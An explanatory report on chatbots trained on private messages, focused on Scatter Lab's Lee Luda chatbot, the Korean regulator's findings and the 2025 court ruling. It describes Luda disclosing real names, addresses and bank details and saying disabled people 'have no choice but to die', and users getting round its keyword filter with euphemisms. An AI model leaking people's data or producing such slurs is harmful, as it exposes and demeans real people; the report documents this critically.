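# Chatbots trained on private messages: consent, leaks, learned prejudice and remedies

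## What does it mean to train a chatbot on private messages?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people. Some chatbots do a job, such as booking a table. Others are what researchers call open-domain systems. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes their aim as chit-chat without a fixed task or topic. A companion chatbot is an open-domain chatbot that a company designs for friendship, romance or emotional support.

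Developers train a chatbot to sound like a person by running a large collection of real conversations through a statistical model and adjusting the model until its replies resemble the ones people gave. Many developers take the conversations from public websites, but a few have used private messages, which people write for a limited audience, such as a partner, a friend or the chatbot itself. The best-documented case is Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot that the company Scatter Lab built from its customers' messenger conversations. Kim (2021) reported that the chatbot gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

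A message is private because of its audience more than its content. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) rely on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It describes any flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. If one of these changes, people's expectations may change too. Someone who texts a friend about a divorce may not mind a lawyer knowing, but would object to a stranger learning of it from a chatbot.

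### Where the messages come from

Private messages reach developers by three routes. One is for a person to export a conversation from a messenger and give it to a company. Scatter Lab's customers did this when they submitted excerpts from KakaoTalk, the messenger most South Koreans use, to an app that gave dating advice. The excerpts included messages from the other person in each conversation, who had not uploaded anything.

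A company can also keep the messages people send directly to its chatbot and train the next version on them. Slides under the name of Replika, an American companion app, list millions of anonymised messages from user logs among the training data, along with the likes and dislikes users gave to replies. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* warns that such text can resurface in a model's output.

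The last route is through a connected account. Google's messenger Allo had a built-in assistant, and because Google did not encrypt the chats end to end, its models could read them and tailor the service to the user. AI agents that read a person's mail have similar access today. Reading a message to answer it does not change the model, so it is not training. But the user cannot tell whether the company also keeps the text for training, and the people who wrote to that user may not know an assistant is involved.

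Privacy regulators also classify data by who supplied it, whichever of these routes it takes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep EU privacy law consistently applied across countries, defines the two categories in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First-party data is data that a company collects from the person concerned, and third-party data is data that reaches the company from someone else. What users tell a bot about themselves is therefore first-party data, while a partner's half of an imported chat is third-party data, even if the chat names the partner.

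### One message in two kinds of chatbot

In an invented example, Hana texts her boyfriend Tom that she cannot face dinner with his parents tonight. Tom answers, "Skip it, I'll tell Mum your migraine's back. Call Priya if you get lonely." Hana later uploads the conversation to an app whose owner promises to analyse the relationship, and the owner uses the messages to build a chatbot.

If the owner builds a retrieval chatbot, which selects an existing sentence as its reply, Tom's answer goes into a response database with millions of others. Months later, a stranger tells the bot that she doesn't feel like going out. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that a retrieval system scores a large set of candidate replies against the conversation and outputs the one with the highest score. The candidates are typically all the replies in the training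 data. If Tom's answer scores highest, the stranger receives all of it, including the mother, the migraine and Priya. The system doesn't rewrite it, because every reply from a retrieval system has to be in the database already, according to *Two are Better than One* (2016). The developer also uses the exchange to train the scoring model, which has to learn to rank Tom's real answer above answers from other conversations.

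A generative chatbot composes its reply word by word. During training, the model receives Hana's message and, at each point in Tom's answer, assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word Tom wrote becomes slightly more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(word | conversation so far, earlier words of the reply) over all the words of the reply. After many such shifts, the stranger might get "Stay in then, I'll think of an excuse", a sentence that appears nowhere in the data. The model has usually picked up Tom's manner without storing his sentence. The exception is memorisation, where a model stores a training text closely enough to reproduce it.

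If Tom wants his answer removed, an engineer can find it in a response database and delete it. But the EDPB points out that a generative model usually holds no separate records that could be isolated, only parameters that represent statistical relationships in the data.

Real products mix the two designs. Roller and colleagues also built a "retrieve and refine" system, which adds a retrieved human sentence to the generator's input so that the generator can copy parts of it. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Replika's founder, *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, covers how the app developed from a product that was 90% scripts and retrieval models.

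### Why developers want private messages

Tom's answer is short, informal and considerate of Hana's feelings. It depends on things only she knows, and it comes in the middle of a long-running conversation. People rarely publish text like that. Text they post for strangers, such as reviews, news comments and forum arguments, teaches a model grammar and facts, but much less about how to respond to someone who has had a bad day.

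Experiments by Roller and colleagues at Facebook suggest how much the right conversations can improve a chatbot. The researchers first trained their models on 1.5 billion examples from public Reddit threads, then on conversations designed to bring out empathy, knowledge and a consistent personality. This extra training improved the models greatly, and small models that had it could match or beat bigger models that didn't. The researchers also observed that sentences written by people tend to be more vibrant than the high-probability sentences a standard generator produces.

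Purpose-made dialogue costs money. The Replika slides mention small amounts of training data from Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks and describe it as "pricey". An archive of real chats that customers have uploaded for another reason costs almost nothing extra and can be enormous. Kim reported that Scatter Lab promoted its dating app as having collected 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations to power its AI.

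That is an argument from convenience, and the Facebook results also count against the idea that private messages are indispensable. Roller and colleagues trained a bot on Reddit threads and purpose-made dialogues, and human judges found it more engaging than Google's Meena by 75% to 25%. They worked only in English, so this doesn't settle what a small Korean company could have done with public Korean text. Still, a developer who claims to need private messages should explain why other text isn't enough.

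### The origin of Replika

Replika grew out of one man's messages. Roman Mazurenko, a Belarusian entrepreneur, died in Moscow in November 2015 when a car hit him. His friend Eugenia Kuyda ran Luka, a start-up with a chatbot app, and had thousands of texts they had exchanged since 2008. According to Sisto in *Chatting With the Dead*, Kuyda asked Mazurenko's friends and relatives for the messages he had sent them and ended up with several thousand. She left out whatever was too personal and, with help from friends who were computer scientists, built a bot that wrote the way he had.

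Luka then let anyone talk to a version of the Mazurenko bot in its app. Strangers wrote in to ask for bots of themselves or of people they had lost, and in March 2017, according to Quartz (2017), the company released Replika. The memorial bot had started with a large collection of old texts, whereas a Replika started blank and learned about its user from what the user typed to it.

Kuyda took more care than a company with a large archive could. She asked the people who held the messages and, as Mazurenko's friend, checked the content for anything too personal. But nobody could ask Mazurenko, and texts he had meant for a few friends now shaped replies to the public. The method also doesn't scale, because no close friend is available to read through billions of sentences.

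### The people in a conversation

An imported chat involves at least four kinds of people. Hana is the uploader, and the only one who saw a sign-up screen. Tom is the counterpart, whose messages Hana uploaded. The later user is a stranger who talks to the finished bot. This person supplied none of the old messages but receives replies shaped by them. Priya and Tom's mother are third parties, who appear in the chat only because someone mentioned them.

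Brown and colleagues use an example to show how hard it is to remove one person's information from training data. Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, and Bob later tells Charlie. If we delete everything Alice wrote, Bob's question still reveals the divorce. If we delete the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, the divorce is still mentioned in Bob's message to Charlie, in a chat that Alice never joined. Brown and colleagues also found a real case of someone sharing another person's information in the published email archive of the energy company Enron, where an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number.

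Brown and colleagues conclude that an individual cannot give informed consent to training at all, because researchers are still working out how large the risks are and because that person's secrets also appear in other people's messages. They say developers should therefore use only text that its writers intended for the public. On this view, Hana's permission would not have been enough even if the app had explained everything to her. One can accept the point about Tom and Priya and still think that Hana may take an uncertain risk with her own words, as people do in medical trials. Data protection law is less strict than this position and allows one interest to be weighed against another.

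### The legal terms

The vocabulary comes mainly from the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Other countries, including South Korea, have close equivalents. A company needs a legal ground for anything it does with personal data. The most familiar ground is consent, which means that a person freely agrees to a specific use after learning what it is. Hana's consent covers, at most, the uses the app told her about, and it does not cover Tom.

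Under a separate rule, purpose limitation, companies may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Hana handed over her chat to get advice about her relationship. Entertaining strangers with a chatbot is a different purpose, and the legal argument is over whether the two are compatible.

Legitimate interest allows a company to use personal data without consent. The EDPB sets out a test in three steps:

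1. The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational agent to assist users is one of the board's own examples, so a chatbot maker should get past this step.
2. The use must be necessary, which includes asking whether a less intrusive way would do. Here the Facebook experiments are awkward for anyone who wants private chats.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect, given whether the data was public, how they stand to the company and where the data came from.

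Tom has no dealings with the app and published nothing, so it is hard to see how he could have expected this use. Privacy International doubts that even indiscriminate collection of public web text can pass such a test.

Special category data, which includes information about health, sexual orientation and religion, gets stricter protection. EU law forbids its use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Hana's migraine is one example, and an archive of couples' chats will contain many others. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

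Pseudonymisation means replacing or removing direct identifiers, so that Tom becomes "user 4471", for example. The result still counts as personal data if someone with further information could work out who he is. Free text is also hard to pseudonymise well. Brown and colleagues point out that people spell out numbers and email addresses in words, or refer to someone only as "she". Tom's mother would still recognise his message even if every name were removed.

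These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU member states agreed their negotiating position on a package of changes to data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would expressly let companies develop and run AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many already rely on that ground, but lawyers dispute it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

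### Two kinds of failure

Things can go wrong with such a chatbot in two ways. In a consent failure, the developer uses data that it should not have used at all, or should not have used for this purpose. In a behaviour failure, the bot does something harmful in conversation, such as leaking a detail, insulting someone or harassing the user.

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several of these harms in a study of 321 privacy incidents. Two of its categories are consent failures: "exclusion", where people get no notice of or control over the use of their data (149 incidents), and "secondary use", where a company uses data collected for one purpose for another without consent (39). The study classes leaks from careless data handling, including Lee Luda's disclosures, as "insecurity" (17). The counts depend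 on what journalists noticed and recorded, so they are a poor guide to how common each failure is. The study also excluded incidents that were only about bias, so it would not count a chatbot's slurs.

Either failure can happen without the other. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline for people in distress, shared data from its conversations to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. Brown and colleagues count the sharing itself as a violation of privacy, even if no model ever repeats a word. Conversely, even if Hana, Tom, Priya and Tom's mother had all read a full explanation and signed, the retrieval chatbot could still tell a stranger about the migraine. If Tom had called someone an ugly name in another message, it could repeat that too. Models can also pick up toxic language from public text. Roller and colleagues used public threads and still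 had to train against it.

EU regulators also treat the two separately. If a developer trains a model on unlawfully obtained data and then makes the model truly anonymous, so that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the original breach should not affect the model's later operation. The owner of Hana's app could then face a fine for how it got Tom's message and still keep running the bot.

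## What happened with the Korean chatbot Lee Luda?

Lee Luda went wrong in both of these ways. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot in December 2020 and took it offline less than three weeks later. Korean newspapers often spell the name Iruda.

### Two apps for reading a partner's feelings

Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, wondered as a student how a girl felt about him, and thought their messages might be better evidence than their meetings. According to an early profile by beSUCCESS, a Korean start-up news site, this idea grew into Text At, an app he first meant for shy teenagers in the same position.

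Text At users answered a few background questions, uploaded a conversation from KakaoTalk or Line, both messaging apps, and received graphs and a report. A more thorough report cost extra, according to SMU wiki's *TextAt*, a Singapore Management University project page. In the app's store description on AppGoblin's *카톡감정분석! 텍스트앳*, Scatter Lab promised to measure the other person's current mood and their "affection, affinity, and intimacy" towards the user. Users could also see how the mood had changed by day, week and month, and how much each person had typed.

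Science of Love followed in 2016 and worked similarly. Users paid to upload a KakaoTalk conversation and learn how much affection the app detected between the partners. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) reported more than 2.7 million downloads in South Korea and Japan.

Both apps depended on the other person's messages, because users presumably already knew their own feelings. But the person being analyzed had no way of knowing what was happening to the conversation, as Oh points out in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*.

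Even the users who uploaded chats got little warning. The privacy policy mentioned using the information for "new service development", but the privacy regulator later held that this was not enough for consent. According to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, users saw no notice when they submitted a chat about what else the company might do with it.

### How the messages became Luda's replies

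That regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), traced the data from the apps to the bot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarizes the findings in English.

From February 2020, Scatter Lab used messages from both apps to develop the chatbot. It trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users, an average of roughly 15,700 per user.

Luda's replies came from a smaller collection, a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Luda was a retrieval chatbot, which means it answered by selecting one of these messages. Users were therefore reading what real young women had written to other people, except for anything Scatter Lab's filters had removed.

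If Hana and Tom had used Science of Love, Tom's answer about the migraine would have gone into the training data but not the response database, because he is a man. Hana's line about dinner with his parents could have gone into that database. So could the messages of a woman who had never opened either app, if her boyfriend had uploaded their conversation and the company had classed her as a woman in her twenties.

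Scatter Lab presented Luda as a 20-year-old student, 163 centimetres tall, who had an Instagram page and wanted to be everyone's first AI friend. Using a database of messages by women of about that age presumably kept the bot's apparent age and gender consistent from one reply to the next.

For about six months before the launch, the company tested Luda with some 2,000 people. Staff picked biased and violent keywords out of their conversations and banned the bot from using them. Kim Jong-yoon described this testing in an interview with Chae (2021), *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, and admitted that it had not been enough, because 820,000 people eventually talked to the bot. If one user in 10,000 would try a particular provocation, it would probably not come up in a pilot of 2,000 people, but about 80 of the 820,000 users would try it.

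Press figures for the amount of data vary. Most reports give 10 billion conversations, the round number in Scatter Lab's publicity, but the regulator counted single messages, so "conversations" overstates the amount. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) gives 100 billion messages. This is probably a translation error, because Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, and 10 billion is 100 of those units.

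### Three weeks on Facebook Messenger

Luda opened to the public on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 (22 December according to The Diplomat). By early January it had more than 320,000 users, about 210,000 of them active each day. The bot used lines from adults' romantic conversations, but according to Choi, 85% of its users were teenagers and another 12% were in their twenties.

Most reports put the final number of users above 750,000. Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) gives 400,000, which may be an earlier count. Kim Jong-yoon's figure of 820,000 is the highest.

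The first complaints were about how users treated the bot. According to Oh, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on 30 December on Arca.live, a male-dominated forum, and caused an outcry. Forum members shared guides to drawing the bot into sexual conversations. Scatter Lab had blocked sexual keywords, but Choi reported in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* that some users got round the filter with euphemisms.

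Kim Jong-yoon responded on 8 January that such behaviour was "fully expected" and that no list of keywords could block every inappropriate conversation. He said the company would keep adding words it had missed. He also rejected comparisons with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from internet users in 2016 and lasted 16 hours. He said Luda would not learn from its users straight away, because human labellers would first mark which remarks were acceptable.

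That answer dealt with abusive users, but by the next day people were arguing about Luda's own replies. Screenshots showed the bot describing both lesbians and subway seats reserved for pregnant women as "disgusting". When asked about disabled people, it replied that they "have no choice but to die".

Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the internet company Daum, posted a screenshot of this kind on 9 January. He blamed the company more than the users who abused the bot, and wanted the company to suspend Luda until it passed a check for discrimination and hatred. He also questioned making the character a 20-year-old woman, since women of that age were easy targets for sexual harassment in South Korea. Kim Jong-yoon later answered that the developers included women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights. The company had expected the harassment but launched Luda anyway.

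Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, defended Luda, writing that the bot was not guilty of embodying young people's prejudices. He worried that the government would respond with rules that held back a young industry, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021).

Meanwhile, customers of Science of Love had begun to suspect that Luda's replies came from their own chats. Some reported seeing real names and detailed addresses. Others typed in an ex-partner's pet name for them and thought the bot answered in a similar tone, as Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*. The names and addresses are stronger evidence than the pet names, because a database of 100 million messages probably contains an affectionate reply to almost anything.

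By 10 January, a hashtag campaign was demanding an immediate end to the service. Scatter Lab told its customers that it had anonymised the data, and apologised for not telling them specifically that the data would be used in new services. It offered to delete the data of anyone who objected and promised to add a notice and a confirmation step before future analyses.

The next day, a Monday, the Korea AI Ethics Association called for a suspension, and Scatter Lab announced one that afternoon. In its statement, which Bu covered in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, the company apologized for the discriminatory remarks and promised to return with a better bot. It maintained that its use of the data had stayed within the privacy policy and regretted only that it had not communicated this clearly. It also claimed to have removed names, nicknames and email addresses, along with all numbers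 and any English text that could form part of an email address.

Yonhap, Oh and The Diplomat date the suspension to Monday, 11 January, while others, including Lee and Chae, give 12 January. The company may have announced the suspension on the 11th and finished shutting down the bot on the 12th.

### What users and civil society groups demanded

On 12 January, a customer who was not satisfied with a suspension posted a petition on the presidential office's website, calling on Scatter Lab to discard the data and close the service permanently. The petitioner also accused the company of training Luda on couples' private conversations while knowing that the bot would attract sexual harassment, as Bu reported in *"Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed" Petition*. This customer saw the two scandals as one, because strangers were harassing a character whose words had come from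 people like the petitioner.

The PIPC began its investigation the same day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe* (Lee, 2021) reports that a commission spokesman told a briefing on 13 January that it had started "today". The two accounts differ by a day. The Korea Internet & Security Agency also took part in the investigation.

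Also on 13 January, four civil society groups, including Lawyers for a Democratic Society and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, called for a thorough investigation and strict punishment. Scatter Lab had collected consent through a sentence telling users that they agreed to the privacy policy by logging in. The groups argued that Korean law required separate consent for each item. They also wanted binding rules for AI because they did not trust companies' goodwill to be enough, according to Choi, in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*.

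Kim Borami, a lawyer in Seoul, told Yonhap that Scatter Lab had obtained broad consent from its users for marketing and advertising, but none for the personal information of the people they had chatted with. The company's offer to delete data on request did little for those people, who would first have had to find out that a partner or former partner had uploaded the chat.

Scatter Lab's tone changed over the week. On 14 January, *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (Chae, 2021) quoted an email in which the company promised full cooperation and an internal fact-finding team, and hoped the affair would not affect other companies and researchers. A day later, the company announced that it would discard Luda's database and model once the investigation ended. It still insisted that there was no risk of a leak and that it was acting only because users were anxious, according to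 The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

The promise did not cover the original chats from Text At and Science of Love, which Scatter Lab would delete only if users asked, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

*AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (Shin, 2021) reports that about 400 people asked the Seoul Eastern District Court on 21 January to make Scatter Lab preserve the database as evidence, and sued the company the next day. They had to show that the database had included their chats, but the petitioner wanted the chats deleted. Holding the data until the PIPC had finished would have satisfied neither side, because it would have delayed deletion and the court did not rule until June 2025, when it found for the plaintiffs.

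On 3 February, civil society groups petitioned the National Human Rights Commission over the bot's prejudiced remarks and Scatter Lab's use of private messages. They asked the commission to recommend compensation for the people whose data the company had used, as Ock reported in *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda*.

The groups also sent a list of reforms, which Lee set out in *"Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology"... Civic Group Files Complaint*. They wanted impact assessments and audits for AI, an equality act that would cover discrimination by AI, stronger rules on consent and pseudonymised data, and a right to refuse profiling and automated decisions. They blamed recent amendments known as the "Data 3 Laws", which in their view had broadly allowed companies to use personal information commercially without consent.

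Not all of these remedies would have helped in Luda's case. A right to refuse automated decisions doesn't help a woman whose old message appears in a stranger's chat, because nobody has made a decision about her. An impact assessment before the launch might have helped if it had forced Scatter Lab to write down whose messages were in the database and what those people had been told.

### What the company said afterwards

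On 28 April 2021 the PIPC fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Oh puts the fine at 133 million won, apparently by mistake. The company replied that it felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility" and would carry out the corrective measures.

By August, Kim Jong-yoon was planning Luda's return. He told Chae that many users had written in after the suspension. One wrote that Luda had wished them a happy birthday when even their parents had not, and that they did not know what to do without the bot. Scatter Lab chose which letters to mention, so we can't tell from them how common such attachment was, but they help explain why the company did not drop the character.

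In the same interview he played down the scandal, saying that 19 of the about 20 screenshots that had caused it were "either manipulated or mosaics". He did not say which one was real. His claim is hard to reconcile with the company's statements in January, when it apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks and admitted to Yonhap that its filters had missed some names, depending on the context.

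The company's account of its data is even harder to reconcile with the PIPC's findings. Scatter Lab told users in January that it had de-identified all the data used for training. The PIPC found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion training messages. Perhaps the company filtered only the response database, which is the part Kim Jong-yoon described in August. His account would then be compatible with the PIPC's, but what the company told users in January would still have been false.

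## Why did the regulator and the court find that users had not consented?

Koo reported that when Scatter Lab promised in January 2021 to discard Luda's database, it still described the material from its two apps as collected with users' consent. The PIPC rejected that claim in April 2021, and a court in Seoul did so too in June 2025.

The commission decided the case at a plenary meeting on 28 April, about 100 days after opening its investigation. It imposed a surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won, a total of 103.3 million won, and ordered Scatter Lab to correct its practices. According to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, this was the country's first sanction against an AI company for processing personal information indiscriminately. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) call it the first South Korean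 case about whether training an AI on personal information goes beyond the purpose for which a company collected it.

### The eight violations

The commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's general privacy law. Jo's account of them comes to eight if we count the children's data once for the apps and once for the chatbot:

1. In the two apps, Scatter Lab collected data from children under 14 without the consent of a parent or guardian.
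2. It processed information about users' sex lives without asking for separate consent.
3. It did not inform users clearly and obtain their clear consent.
4. It kept the data of members who had left.
5. It neither destroyed nor stored separately the data of people who had not used the apps for over a year.
6. Through Luda, it again collected data from children under 14 without a parent's or guardian's consent.
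7. It used KakaoTalk messages to train and run Luda, which went beyond the purpose of collection.
8. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, it published AI models along with chat sentences that contained identifying details.

The first five concern the apps, so Scatter Lab would have broken the law even if it had never built a chatbot. But poor data management in the apps also affected which messages could end up in the chatbot. Someone who left Science of Love in 2019 had good reason to think their chats had been deleted, but the chats may still have been on the company's servers in February 2020, when it began using customers' messages for Luda.

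South Korean law requires separate consent for sensitive information, including information about sex lives, and the PIPC has continued to enforce this rule. In November 2024, it fined Meta 21.6 billion won for inferring users' religious and political views from their activity without such consent. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min describes the case in *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

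### What users agreed to by logging in

Scatter Lab claimed that users had consented because the privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" among the uses of personal information. The company treated logging in as agreement to the policy. Since Luda was a new service, the company concluded that its customers had agreed to the use of their chats for Luda. Park (2021) describes this reasoning and the commission's response in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*.

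The commission found that logging in to an app whose terms contain a clause on new services is not "explicit consent", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary. People log in because they want to use the app, so logging in doesn't show whether they agree with each clause of a policy they may not have opened.

The commission also objected to the phrase "new service development" because nobody reading it could have expected Luda. According to Park's summary, the commission found it hard to accept that users had agreed to a new service in which other people might see the contents of their conversations. A customer of Science of Love might have guessed that the company would use old chats to improve its affection scores or to launch a similar app for friendships. Both of those services would analyze a chat the customer uploaded and return the result to the customer, whereas Luda showed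 the customer's sentences to strangers.

The commission also reasoned that if a company could rely on such vague words, users would lose some of their right to control information about themselves and might suffer harm they could not predict. It concluded that the permission did not cover Luda. The company could then use the chats only for the purpose for which people had uploaded them, which was to get relationship advice, and that purpose did not include a chatbot for the public.

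These objections are independent, so fixing one would not have fixed the other. If Scatter Lab had added a box for users to tick beside the words "new service development", users would have done something more deliberate than logging in, but they still couldn't have foreseen Luda. A plain description of the chatbot deep in the privacy policy would have disclosed Luda, but users would still have done nothing more than log in to accept it. Yoon Jong-in, who chaired the commission, said after the decision that companies must both inform people clearly and obtain their consent.

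Luda was a retrieval chatbot, and the point about exposure is most persuasive for its response database, because users received those messages word for word. But the commission's finding on purpose covered training the model as well as running the service, so a company can't assume that it may train on old chats as long as its bot composes its own replies. Min reads the case as confirming that the Act applies to training data.

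Park is somewhat sympathetic to companies in this position. By the time a company thinks of a new use for a large collection of text, it is difficult to ask everyone for consent again, so companies tend to word the original consent broadly. When Scatter Lab launched Science of Love in 2016, it may well not have known that it would later build a chatbot.

Still, the difficulty seems smaller here than in most cases. Scatter Lab ran the apps and could have shown active customers a notice the next time they opened them. It promised to do roughly that in January 2021, after the scandal broke. It would have had trouble reaching people who had left or stopped using the apps, but the law already required it to destroy the data of those who had left, and to destroy or separately store the data of those inactive for a year.

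### Children under 14

No wording would have been enough for children under 14, because a company needs the consent of a parent or guardian to collect their data. Scatter Lab had not set an age limit or checked ages. The commission found that it had collected data from 48,000 children through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Luda, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). These figures add up to 207,000, though a child who used more than one service may have been counted more than once.

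The children who used the apps had uploaded conversations, while those who used Luda had talked to a bot built from other people's conversations. It isn't clear how many of the 168,000 app accounts were among the roughly 600,000 whose messages trained the model. Scatter Lab had reason to expect young customers, since its chief executive had first intended Text At for teenagers. After the decision, the company told Yonhap that it was working to restrict its services for children under 14.

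### The other person in the chat

South Korean law defines personal information as information about a living individual, starting with information that identifies the person, for instance by full name or image (Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, *Personal Information Protection Act*, 2020). This wording applies regardless of who provided the information, so Tom's answer about the migraine is his personal information if it identifies him, even though Hana uploaded it.

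The commission's reported reasoning is about what the apps' users could foresee and what they had agreed to. None of the eight violations is a failure to ask the people those users were talking to for consent. The commission does not appear to have required Scatter Lab to obtain that consent, although Kim Borami and other critics had raised the issue in January.

A regulator has reason to hesitate before requiring Scatter Lab to get Tom's consent just to analyse the chat, because Hana could then not seek advice about him without telling him. People have a legitimate interest in getting help with their relationships, and they often need help with the other person's messages. But this interest justifies only the advice. It doesn't justify keeping Tom's message and using it to build a product for strangers.

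The finding about purpose protects Tom only indirectly. If Scatter Lab had used the chats only for relationship advice, his message would never have reached a chatbot. But if the company had fully described Luda to Hana and she had agreed, that would have resolved the commission's reported objections about consent, and Tom would still have known nothing about it.

### The judgment of June 2025

The users' own case took much longer. According to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, 286 people had applied to join a collective lawsuit by the evening of 21 January 2021. Shin put the number who went to court that week at about 400. Their law firm, Taerim, wanted the court to preserve both Luda's database and the original collection of chats, and it planned to base the claim for damages on the results of the government investigation.

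On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court found for the plaintiffs. It held that Scatter Lab had used the chats without clear and meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, an entry in the law firm's tracker of AI cases. The court thus agreed with the PIPC that users had not consented, and it rejected the company's fallback arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that it needed no consent because the training was scientific research.

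In *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action*, Lee (2025) calls the plaintiffs users of the chatbot. This is a little misleading, because the suit was about the chats used to build Luda, and someone who had never talked to the bot could have a claim.

The court awarded between 100,000 won (then about $73) and 400,000 won per person. The published summaries don't give the final number of plaintiffs or the reason the amounts differed. The court may have awarded more to people whose chats contained sensitive information, such as details of their sex lives, than to people whose chats contained only names or addresses. This is a guess, but it would match the extra protection the Act gives to sensitive data.

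Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Hogan Lovells still listed the appeal as pending in April 2026, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December.

### The exemption for scientific research

If the appeal court disagrees, it will most likely be over the research argument. South Korea amended its privacy law in February 2020, the same month Scatter Lab began using the chats for Luda. Under the new Article 28-2, a company may process pseudonymised information without consent for purposes such as statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. *Special Cases concerning Pseudonymized Information* gives the article in English. The exemption plays a large role in South Korean practice, and IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* describes pseudonymisation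 there as a "regulatory gateway" to data that companies would otherwise need consent to use.

The exemption applied only if Scatter Lab had pseudonymised the messages and used them for one of the permitted purposes.

The PIPC found that the company had left names and contact details in the training messages, so it failed the first condition. Park adds that the commission objected to the company sharing messages from the response database without pseudonymising them. Because the data was not pseudonymised, the commission did not need to decide whether building a commercial chatbot can be scientific research, and no such ruling appears in the accounts of its decision.

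The commission treated the GitHub files differently. Under the second paragraph of Article 28-2, a company that gives pseudonymised information to a third party must leave out anything that could identify an individual. The commission found that Scatter Lab had broken this rule because the published sentences included first names along with other details. The rule applies only to data shared under the exemption, so the commission seems to have accepted that publishing models for other developers could qualify as research, and to have faulted Scatter Lab for doing it carelessly.

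The Seoul court went further than the commission and rejected the company's argument on both conditions. The finding on pseudonymisation is mostly about facts and looks hard to overturn, given what the PIPC found in the messages. The finding on research is a matter of interpretation. Other companies will care about this one because, if it is overturned on appeal, a developer that removes identifiers more carefully than Scatter Lab did could try the same argument.

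Some lawyers had read the exemption more broadly than the court later did. Park wrote in May 2021 that it allows companies to pseudonymise data to develop new services. Park's firm, Shin & Kim, advised clients that month to consider pseudonymisation as a way to use chats, images and recordings freely. If they are right, the company could have used properly pseudonymised messages for "new service development", even though that purpose was too vague for users to have consented to it.

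The best case for Scatter Lab is probably that a developer who trains a model to rank replies is looking for patterns across millions of messages and has no interest in who wrote any one of them. A linguist does something similar with a collection of conversations, and the wording of Article 28-2 doesn't exclude companies. The argument is much weaker for the response database, because there the company wanted the individual sentences so that it could send them to the public. That is hard to call research, even with the names thoroughly removed.

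Park considers it nearly impossible to find and remove every personal detail in free text, and suggests that the authorities should not punish a company for details it misses unless it acted on purpose or with gross negligence. Park admits that companies would still struggle to know how thorough they had to be. Such a rule would help developers that tried to remove personal details but made mistakes, so it would have done little for Scatter Lab, which, according to the commission, had not tried at all to remove them from its training data.

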